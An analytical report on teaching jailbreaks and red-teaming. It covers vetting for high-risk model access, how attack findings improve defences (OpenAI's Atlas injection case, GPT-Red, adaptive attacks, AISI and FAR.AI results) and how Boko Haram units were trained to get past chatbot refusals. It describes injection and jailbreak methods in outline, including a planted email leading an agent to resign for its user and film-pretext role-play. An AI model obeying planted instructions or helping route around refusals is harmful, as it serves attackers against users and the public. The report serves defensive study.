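The strongest reason for vetting users is that the alternatives, blocking everybody or trusting everybody, are worse when safeguards can't reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of a model with Mythos's hacking abilities. Checking identities also makes abusers easier to trace, which should deter some people. It is hard to know how much crime vetting prevents, because people with bad intentions may not apply and may use another company's model instead.

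The burden on honest people is easier to see. An individual can't get Red Team Access, however skilled. Independent bug hunters can use Defense Access to confirm a flaw, but they need the tier above to write exploits. A small testing firm without an established credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a flaw, needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security and evidence of recent client work. These requirements are hard for a new firm to meet, and the access might have helped it win the clients.

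Students have a similar problem. A university can apply as an organisation, but the proofs that Anthropic lists for Red Team Access are for in-house teams, testing firms and government teams, and a class doesn't fit any of these well. Anthropic accepts OffSec's OSCP certificate as evidence, but candidates for it have to practise breaking into systems, which the general models are meant to block. Students can still practise without AI, but they will then have less experience with the tools that employers increasingly use.

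Money and location also affect who gets access. The programme isn't open to people on Claude's free plan. A bank probably already has the required devices, network controls and background checks, while a two-person firm in a poorer country may be unable to afford them. Anthropic offsets some of this by letting people who maintain free software apply for Defense Access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it also promises $35 million in credits to organisations that work on open-source security. Microsoft's use of regional experts may bring in people whom an American company would otherwise overlook, though Microsoft still has to hear of them.

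The same check can be sensible on one rung and excessive on another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for access and ten of them plan to misuse it. If vetting turns away 90 percent of the ten and 20 percent of everyone else, it stops nine attackers and excludes 198 honest people, or 22 for each attacker. Excluding that many honest people is reasonable when the access would help somebody attack a power grid. It would be absurd for a password game, and it seems excessive for well-known jailbreaks, which the nine could look up anyway.

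Developers could exclude fewer people without opening the higher levels of access to everyone. The lawyer from Melbourne who did best on the original Arena had no security job, but did have a public record of breaking guarded models. Gray Swan uses such records when it invites people to private work. Skill doesn't prove honesty, so developers would still need to check applicants' identities and have them sign a contract, but they wouldn't need to require that applicants have an employer.

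A university could take responsibility for the students in its classes, as Calgary did with its signed agreements. The developer could then relax the safeguards only inside the university's lab and only for attacks on the lab's practice machines. Students could still repeat an attack outside the lab, as most of Trabelsi's students did, but they would not have the model with relaxed safeguards there.

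## Whether attack findings make models harder to break

An attack that a student or contestant discovers protects nobody until a developer acts on it. The developer has to learn of the attack, build a defence against it, and check that the defence also stops attacks it wasn't built for. Findings get lost at every step, and a finding that makes it through all of them may block only one of thousands of ways to attack the model.

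### From a successful attack to a better defence

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case in which every step worked, from finding an attack to releasing a retrained agent. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to look for prompt injections against the agent in its web browser, Atlas. The attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks that had worked on the old one, and released it to all Atlas users. The company also uses records of such attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

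Many attacks found by outsiders never reach the developer, because the finder keeps them private, posts them on X or writes to an address that nobody monitors. Others reach the developer but add little, like the dozens of near-copies of one template in Gray Swan's concealment contest.

A report can also contain too few examples to train on. A developer can quickly block the wording of a single prompt, but it needs many varied examples to train a model to resist the idea behind the prompt. OpenAI says that human testers produce valuable examples but can't supply the volume or variety that training requires. Somebody therefore has to turn each good find into hundreds of variations, and a company that doesn't may fix only the example it received.

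The last step is to test the repair. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but according to The Decoder, AISI couldn't verify the final version. The finding probably improved the safeguards, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm by how much.

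A repair may also weaken when the company trains its next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, gave safe answers to 94.3 percent of the most severe biology prompts when tested without its classifiers, compared with 95.8 percent for GPT-5.5. It also refused only about 1 percent of harmless biology questions, down from 8 percent, so OpenAI may have accepted the small loss in safety to get a more useful model. For GPT-6 Astra, the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they still failed.

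### Do flaws ever run out?

Software engineers argued about the value of finding flaws long before chatbots. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned the usual assumption that every flaw a friendly researcher finds is one fewer for criminals. If a program contains a huge number of flaws, criminals will probably never find the one the researcher reported. In that case, publishing it mostly harms users, because attackers learn about it and many people are slow to install the patch.

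Rescorla expressed this as a condition. Publishing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₂

Here p is the chance that criminals would have found the flaw anyway. C₁ is the damage they would do while only they knew about it, and C₂ is the damage that attackers do after publication. With invented figures of 25 for C₁ and 100 for C₂, publication helps only if p is above 80 percent.

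To estimate p, Rescorla looked in a public database for signs that flaws were running out. If they were, people should have found fewer in each release as it aged. Among flaws introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even on assumptions that favoured flaw-finding, the number of undiscovered flaws took roughly two and a half to three and a half years to halve, and the data were also consistent with no decline. Rescorla argued that so much effort ought to have had a more visible effect, but didn't claim to have proved that finding flaws is useless.

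Readers on a cryptography mailing list raised several objections. One wrote that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs, which would make p much higher. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and deserved more study. Another reader said the real benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds conclusive solutions to whole problems. A third objected that the paper had left out automated attacks, which let a small group of criminals do a lot of damage before anyone else knows about a flaw.

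Later evidence was somewhat more favorable to hunting for flaws. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment estimated how fast people were depleting the flaws in OpenBSD, a free operating system. A larger study in 2006 found that the decline began later and was slower than Ozment first calculated. So flaws did become scarcer in at least one program, but it took a long time.

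Rescorla's condition is easier to meet for a jailbreak of a closed model. The developer can change the safeguards before anyone publishes the jailbreak, so C₂ can be close to zero. Rescorla similarly argued that faster automatic patching of software would make disclosure more attractive. Reporting a jailbreak privately therefore does little harm, but it may not help much if thousands of others work on the same model.

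### A simple model of closing flaws

Suppose a model has N flaws, all equally easy to find, and its developer has fixed k of them. A flaw that a later attacker finds at random has a k/N chance of already being fixed. An attacker who keeps searching needs, on average, 1 ÷ (1 − k/N) finds to get one that works. The figures below are invented.

| Case | N | Fixes | Flaws closed (k) | Chance a find is already closed | Average finds needed |
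|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flaws | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 2 |
| Many flaws | 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| Many flaws, but three fixes close 1,000 each | 10,000 | 50 | 3,047 | 30% | 1.4 |

The same 50 fixes stop half of the attacker's finds in the first case and almost none in the second. In the third case, three fixes provide nearly all of the protection because each blocks a whole class of attacks, such as every attempt to hide a forbidden question in a cipher. Even then, the attacker needs fewer than two finds on average to succeed, because a determined person can try again.

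Language models are probably closer to the second and third cases, because researchers can generate universal jailbreaks in bulk from public techniques. There are so many ways to make a request in ordinary language that N may have no practical limit.

The assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find is clearly wrong, though. Rescorla thought that software probably had some obvious flaws that people kept rediscovering and many more that they rarely found. If 20 obvious jailbreaks out of 10,000 accounted for half of all finds, fixing those 20 would prevent half of later finds.

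Students of the same course tend to try the same techniques, so their reports should be useful for fixing the flaws that other people with the same training, including any criminals, would find. But a thousand more beginners would mostly find those flaws again, and their failure to break a model would be weak evidence that an expert would fail too.

### When the attacker adapts

Developers often test a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks, which is like checking only the k flaws they have already fixed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how much protection 12 published defences still provide when the attacker can respond to them. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

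The automated attacks worked in a loop. In one version, a language model wrote several candidate attacks, and a program tried them on the defended system. A second model rated each attack from 1 to 10 for how close it came to succeeding. The program then sent some of the attempts, with the system's responses, back to the first model, which wrote improved attacks. Another version also retrained the attacking model during the loop, rewarding it for higher scores.

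| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 tested) | Repeats the user's request, marks trusted text or adds a safety instruction | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Teaches the model to resist a collection of examples | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate model blocks suspicious text | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
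| Secret checks (2) | A hidden test reveals whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | Over 80% for one, 76% to 95% for the other |

The second row matters most to people who collect attacks. One of those defences, MetaSecAlign, let through 2 percent of the attacks in a standard test set but 96 percent of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed, but generating new attacks against the current version of the model throughout its training did help.

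The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges required an indirect prompt injection against an agent doing office tasks or booking travel. The contestants beat every challenge. On a selected set of defences and tasks, they collectively succeeded in 100 percent of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

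Comparing hundreds of people with one search program doesn't show which of them finds attacks with fewer resources. The contest's organisers also included Schulhoff, whose company sells training in how to find such attacks. But most of the paper's main contributors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had less reason to exaggerate how well humans did.

Individual attempts usually failed. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1 percent of attempts worked without a defence called MELON and 0.4 percent with it. These rates probably understate what the contestants could do, because the scoring rewarded short attacks and contestants kept trimming ones that already worked. The comparison is also noisy. On five of six models, attacks succeeded more often with a filter called PromptGuard than without it, though a filter seems unlikely to have helped the attackers.

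The 12 defences still had some value. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and they gave their attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Their results show that testing a defence against a collection of past attacks is a poor way to predict whether it will survive an attacker who studies it.

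### An attacker that never gets tired

OpenAI's GPT-Red applies the lesson from image recognition on a very large scale. It was trained by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models improve by competing. GPT-Red earned a reward when it got a defender to fail, for example by tricking it into following an instruction hidden in a web page. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they couldn't win by refusing everything. As they got better, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

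In each practice scenario, OpenAI specified which text the attacker controlled, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. The training used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Gray Swan's concealment contest. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of them, while human testers broke it in 13 percent. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. Nasr and colleagues had reported the opposite result nine months earlier, although the two studies used different tasks and target models. GPT-Red had also practised far more than any person could, and OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made.

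GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live product, an AI agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results in July 2026.

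The benefit to OpenAI's own models appears to be large. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in needless refusals.

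But GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 91 percent of another set of injections, which were hidden in search results and the output of other tools. And when OpenAI tested jailbreaks in long conversations without its production classifiers, the model did about as well as GPT-5.5. Better resistance to prompt injection evidently doesn't guarantee better resistance to jailbreaks.

GPT-5.6 Sol had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so OpenAI's best-sounding figure, that only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections beat the model, partly reflects its familiarity with that attacker. The tests of GPT-6 Astra were better designed. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. Astra refused a high proportion of them, and it also improved against unfamiliar attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation. Its resistance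 to indirect injections rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it sells, because a tool that breaks nearly every model it attacks would be very useful to criminals. That is sensible, but it means outside researchers can't check the comparison with humans, and other developers can't use GPT-Red to test their own agents. Those developers have to build something similar or continue to rely on people.

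### How long an expert needs

The most useful independent measure of progress is AISI's record of how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares biological misuse tests on two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

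In the simple model above, a developer fixing flaws one at a time would have to fix 97.5 percent of them to make an attacker search 40 times as long. No developer is likely to have done that for a language model. The gain more plausibly came from blocking well-known attacks and adding defences that work against whole classes of attack. AISI credits new training methods, extra monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

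The improvement is also uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Developers can do least to protect models that people download, since anyone can remove the safeguards from their own copy.

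AISI has broken every system in its published tests, and the time it needs has not clearly risen since 2025. GPT-5.5 took six hours, close to the seven hours from the year before, but the later test was about hacking, and hacking requests are harder to tell apart from legitimate work than requests about biological weapons. Some of AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also took only hours, and according to Penligent, the model seemed to do as well on hacking tests with them as it did without safeguards.

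The hours experts need to break a model are a rough measure of its defences, because the experts improve too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team using its own algorithm to send thousands of questions to a model that had refused to help, until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. If a jailbreak takes six hours with better tools, the defence may well have improved since the previous year.

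Measuring the cost of an attack in dollars makes it easier to compare companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker must spend to reliably jailbreak four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6, but it had inside information about the model's safeguards.

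### How much of this came from human attackers

Defences have improved during the same years in which attacking models became a taught skill, but several other things changed at the same time.

Models' growing capability seems to explain little of their improved resistance to attack. When AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attacks from one of Gray Swan's contests, differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies says the gains came mainly from companies investing in specific defences.

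Companies also made their classifiers stricter. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as earlier ones, and OpenAI warns that they hinder some honest users. A developer can make jailbreaks harder by refusing more borderline requests, without learning anything from attackers. OpenAI also added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. When they detect a warning sign, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

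OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, or about 80 years of continuous work. It lists better coverage of the jailbreaks found in this search among the main improvements to that model's safeguards. OpenAI credits the next gain to new training techniques. In its jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of forbidden hacking requests, and Astra refused 91.5 percent.

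The human contribution is harder to see, partly because automated systems absorb it. Some of the long-conversation jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests are based on strategies from its internal red-teaming exercises. OpenAI also says it can imitate techniques it sees real attackers using and train against the results. A trick that somebody invented on Discord may survive this way for years without any record of who thought of it. Contests also supply scenarios that developers didn't design, such as the ones OpenAI used to compare GPT-Red with people.

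The best-documented human contribution comes from small expert teams. AISI worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers, and both companies worked to fix the attacks it reported. Anthropic's public classifier challenge also exposed weaknesses. There is weaker evidence that the much larger number of people who play games or take courses help make models safer. Their attacks have gone into public collections, but nobody seems to have shown that these attacks made a deployed model harder to break.

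A developer could test whether human attacks add anything to training by training three copies of the same model with the same amount of computing power. One would train only on attacks from an automated system, another only on attacks from people, and the third on a mixture. New attackers, both human and automated, would then try to break each copy. If the copy trained on the mixture resisted them no better than the one trained on automated attacks alone, the human attacks would add little to training, though they could still be useful for testing.

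### What people still add

The evidence from GPT-Red suggests that teaching more people to write individual prompt injections will do little for a developer that can afford its own automated attacker. In the Atlas project, OpenAI's attacker also found strategies that appeared in neither the company's human testing nor outside reports. People may have found others that it missed, but OpenAI doesn't report that comparison.

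People still have to decide what an automated attacker should look for, and to check what it finds. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This exploited a weakness in the scoring rather than the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Someone who has never broken a model would probably find it harder to notice this kind of mistake or to think of a realistic scenario.

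Outsiders also provide a check on the developer, because a company that builds the attacker, the defender and the test can overlook the same weakness in all three. AISI used human judgement and its own tools to find new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, despite OpenAI's very large automated search. OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red.

Attack training may be most valuable for the engineers who build defences and applications. Nasr and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a new defence to try to break it by hand, because its designer is often best placed to see its weaknesses. This advice also suits a small company that connects a model to its customers' email, because it can't use GPT-Red.

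Along with its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that leading companies already use. The large developers behind the two models that broke for under $300 could probably gain more by adopting those defences than by recruiting another thousand people to find jailbreaks.

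## Whether teaching attacks helps malicious users

Some of the people who learn to find jailbreaks will want to use them for harm. Public teaching adds to this danger only if it teaches a malicious person a method they couldn't easily have learned elsewhere. The method must also work on a model they can access when they try it, and the model's answer must give them uplift, meaning help beyond what they already had.

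The effects of these conditions multiply. Suppose 100 people with bad intentions take a course and half of them learn to jailbreak a model. If 90 percent of that half would have learned anyway, and the method works for 40 percent of the rest, the course has given a jailbreak to 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2 people who wouldn't otherwise have had one. If only half would have learned anyway, the number rises to 10. If the jailbroken model's answers are useless, the course has done no damage in either case.

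Nobody seems to have measured these shares for a real course. The best evidence comes from studies of malicious users themselves.

### Lessons in Boko Haram's camps

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study called *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria. One of the movement's two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to the international network of Islamic State (ISIS).

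According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former ISWAP members said foreign operatives came to their camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. A former commander recalled first seeing OpenAI's logo at one of these workshops in 2023 or 2024 (Chow 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). The trainers used a projector to show how to question a chatbot and get around its refusals. They also supplied laptops with encryption software and set up paid accounts with several AI companies.

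Both factions then created their own AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to 20 people. However, in Dominican Republic Post's *'Just ask Grok'* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, one former commander described a unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots, so they passed questions up to the unit, which sent back answers. When a chatbot refused, unit members could try another company's or ask the foreign trainers for help. If an account was no longer safe to use, they moved to another.

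A group organised like this needs only a few people who can jailbreak a model, so it would gain little from a thousand more places on public courses. But because it is organised this way, one capable recruit could teach a whole faction what they had learned.

All of this rests on what people remembered. Dexter Ingram, who once led the US State Department's work on countering violent extremism, writes in *The Handler Was the App* that the study is "field testimony, not server logs". The memories weren't always recent, and published accounts disagree on the latest date they cover. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, while Chow reports that the study covers use as late as mid-2025. One former ISWAP commander said they had received an answer on everything, but others described refusals they had to work around. Both may be right if the units usually got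 an answer in the end. Without the chat records, nobody can check which methods worked or whether the answers were correct.

The central claim that outsiders trained commanders to get past safeguards is still fairly credible. Former members of both factions described such training, although they named different jihadist contacts as their teachers. Juelich had also worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, which helped her win people's trust. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported his own early findings, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

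No public course, game or contest appears in the published accounts as the source of a method. The trainers may have used public material, but the interviewees apparently didn't say where the trainers had learned. One commander said users could get past a refusal by claiming they needed the details for a film. People were sharing similar role-play on Reddit in early 2023, and many people could think of it without lessons.

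### Other places to learn

Some extremists began experimenting with chatbots before there was much teaching material to study. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, a frequent user of a chat server run by Islamic State claimed to have asked it for advice, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. That was a month before the earliest copy of the DAN jailbreak that Shen and colleagues found, and five months before Gandalf was released.

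Supporters of such groups also teach each other. According to the Al Jazeera article, researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks terrorists' use of the internet, infiltrated a technical forum where supporters of Islamic State explained how to use AI and get round its restrictions. CREST describes a similar habit among extremists on social media, where banned users discuss their bans to show others where a platform's limits are.

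Some of this teaching material is poor. ActiveFence's *AI Through the Lens of ISIS* describes a pamphlet that sorts AI tools into five groups and gives little detail about any of them. ActiveFence sells protection against online abuse, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but its description makes the pamphlet seem less useful than an ordinary beginner's guide.

A person inside one of these networks has teachers who share their aims and can help when something goes wrong. A commercial course would teach them to attack a made-up company's chatbot, and they would usually have to pay by card.

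People who act alone have no such teachers, so they could learn more from a public lesson. Some evidence suggests that they use chatbots. According to DW, an expert told the British parliament that court filings increasingly contain chat logs in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or justifications for an attack. This doesn't show that the suspects used jailbreaks or that the chatbots gave them the instructions.

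Malicious users may not need a jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with roughly 2,500 prompts, asking each question once and using no jailbreaks. Ingram reports that the models complied 17 percent of the time when a prompt stated a harmful purpose, and 42 percent when the same request came with the claim that it was for research, an excuse that takes no training to think of.

The models refused about 80 percent of questions on explosives, but only around a third of those on getting firearms. Learning to attack models should therefore matter more to someone trying to build a bomb than to someone looking for a gun, because the bomb-maker will meet more refusals. These figures are averages that include many free models, so they aren't a reliable guide to any leading chatbot's refusal rate.

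### What public techniques still achieve

Many jailbreaks stop working within months, which would limit the harm from teaching them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, tested how much an attacker could still do with mostly public techniques.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a collection of 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as fictional settings, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text. Most came from published papers, code sites and online communities, and the researchers devised a few themselves. They say some of the blocks behind successful jailbreaks would take about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

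Timm and colleagues tried each combination on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They began with eight requests per area. If a combination worked on at least half of these, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the full set in any one area.

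| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's combinations succeeded about 12 times as often as the program's random ones on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini. Both used the same public building blocks, and the expert's main advantage was knowing which ones tend to work and which go well together. A good course teaches this, so the gap roughly indicates how much that knowledge helps. It probably overstates the effect of a course, because a beginner would choose better than a random program and few graduates would match an experienced red-teamer.

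The costs are also lower than most criminals would face, because they are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. But the researchers left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, which can work better against well-defended models. The two models with no successful jailbreaks may therefore be less secure than those results suggest, and the UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information, did jailbreak GPT-5.6.

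Timm and colleagues rarely copied a public prompt word for word, because they expected developers to have blocked the best-known wordings. Instead, they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. A criminal would likewise get little from a list of old prompts and much more from a lesson on why they had worked. But that lesson also keeps a course useful to defenders after the prompts go out of date, so it is hard to design a course that stays useful to defenders but not to criminals.

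Developers can make some methods fail. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four areas, at least as many worked on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. A malicious user can also switch to a different model, as the Boko Haram units did. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). A jailbreak that fails on Claude or GPT may still be worth learning if it works on another capable model.

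The Nigerian accounts can't show whether the trainers' methods would work today, because most of the use they describe dates from 2024 and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then. That is probably true of the best-protected models, given FAR.AI's results and the hours that experts now need to break them. But FAR.AI's results also suggest that it isn't true of the whole industry.

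### How much the answers help

Juelich's interviewees said AI had helped them build more powerful explosives. One said it had also persuaded commanders to send 20 fighters on some missions where they would once have sent 200. According to HSToday, the study doesn't measure how much more capable the group became or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. A group can also get better at fighting through experience, and a former member may credit the chatbot for that improvement.

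Much of the help probably didn't depend on jailbreaks. In the study's best-known example, ISWAP commanders wanted fighters to jump motorcycles over the trenches around military bases, as they had seen someone do in a film, and asked a chatbot how. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A chatbot has no obvious reason to refuse a question about jumping a motorcycle over a ditch, so stopping people from learning jailbreaks wouldn't have prevented this. But the chatbots did refuse some questions about designing explosives, and the units' training helped them get answers.

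There are good reasons to doubt that AI changes terrorism much. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Groups often prefer these methods because they are dependable. According to The Decoder, chatbots mostly make existing knowledge easier to find, but that can help someone who would otherwise have to experiment with explosives. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter told Juelich.

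Timm and colleagues checked that the answers were specific and relevant, but didn't test whether they were correct or gave an attacker anything new. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse, but more recent work, which Timm and colleagues cite, found that this effect disappears as models become more capable. A developer therefore can't count on a jailbroken model giving bad advice. Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of the responses in its test gave more help than a search engine would have, although that test involved no jailbreaks.

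Developers' reports are evidence that capable attackers misuse these systems too. As an example of misuse by a nation state, Timm and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on disrupting a cyber espionage campaign orchestrated with AI. Professional hackers working for a government would probably have little need for an introductory course. After Juelich's study appeared, OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic mentioned its automated safeguards and threat intelligence teams. Both companies hold the chat records that Juelich lacked, so it would help if they published how often banned users had used a known public technique.

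### If abusers can manage without the lessons

People who defend public teaching can reply that serious abusers already have teachers. The Nigerian study supports them, at least for organised groups with foreign backing. But most potential offenders don't have a visiting trainer, and many would give up if the work were too hard. Suppose learning to jailbreak a model takes 40 hours of reading forums and failing, or 10 hours with a well-made course. A group that has set up a unit for the purpose could manage either, but a fraudster who is willing to spend 20 hours could learn only from the course. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" consists of people like this fraudster.

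John Laliberte, a former vulnerability researcher at the US National Security Agency, told Fortune (2025), speaking of AI in general, that even a small group without much money can now make an impact. If jailbreaking is the remaining obstacle for such a group, cheap and clear lessons remove part of it. There seems to be no documented case of a public course helping attackers in this way, but investigators rarely have a reason to ask suspects where they learned to write prompts.

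The form of the teaching probably matters more than the subject. A malicious player of a password game still has a lot of work to do before they can get weapons advice from a guarded model. A finished tool that assembles and tests jailbreaks would let them skip the learning and most of that work. FAR.AI therefore removed details of the successful jailbreaks from its public report. It gave the full version to AI developers before publication, and governments and established security researchers can apply for it.

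Another reply is that nobody needs to jailbreak a free model whose safeguards someone has already removed. Tech Against Terrorism's test included two such models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of its requests. People can run them on their own computers, so no company can stop them by closing an account. The availability of these models is a serious weakness in any plan to reduce harm by restricting lessons on jailbreaks.

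Yet the Boko Haram units paid for subscriptions to commercial chatbots, replaced lost accounts and asked for help with refusals. Presumably the commercial products gave better answers or were easier to use, since running a large model takes expensive hardware that a solar-powered room in a camp is unlikely to have. Free models have improved since 2024, so a similar group might choose one now. But as long as the most capable models are closed, knowing how to jailbreak them is still useful to people who want the best answers.

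Defenders of teaching also argue that secrecy keeps the people who protect AI systems from learning about attacks. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers each hold different pieces of information about terrorists' use of AI. She proposes a centre where officials with security clearances and representatives of AI companies could share it. Such a centre could tell large developers about new attack methods without teaching those methods to the public.

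Teaching attacks only to people with a clearance or an invitation would do much less for an engineer at a small company, who is unlikely to have either and depends on public lessons to learn about indirect prompt injection. A thief could learn from those public lessons too, but the lessons offer little to someone who wants a chatbot's help with a bomb.

The large developers still need people who understand jailbreaks. Juelich wants developers to test their safeguards against groups that share methods, coach each other and return with new accounts after a ban. Most contests and bounties instead measure whether one person's attack gets past one model. To imitate the units in Nigeria, a company would have to train a team of attackers to work together for months and let them try competitors' models when its own refused.
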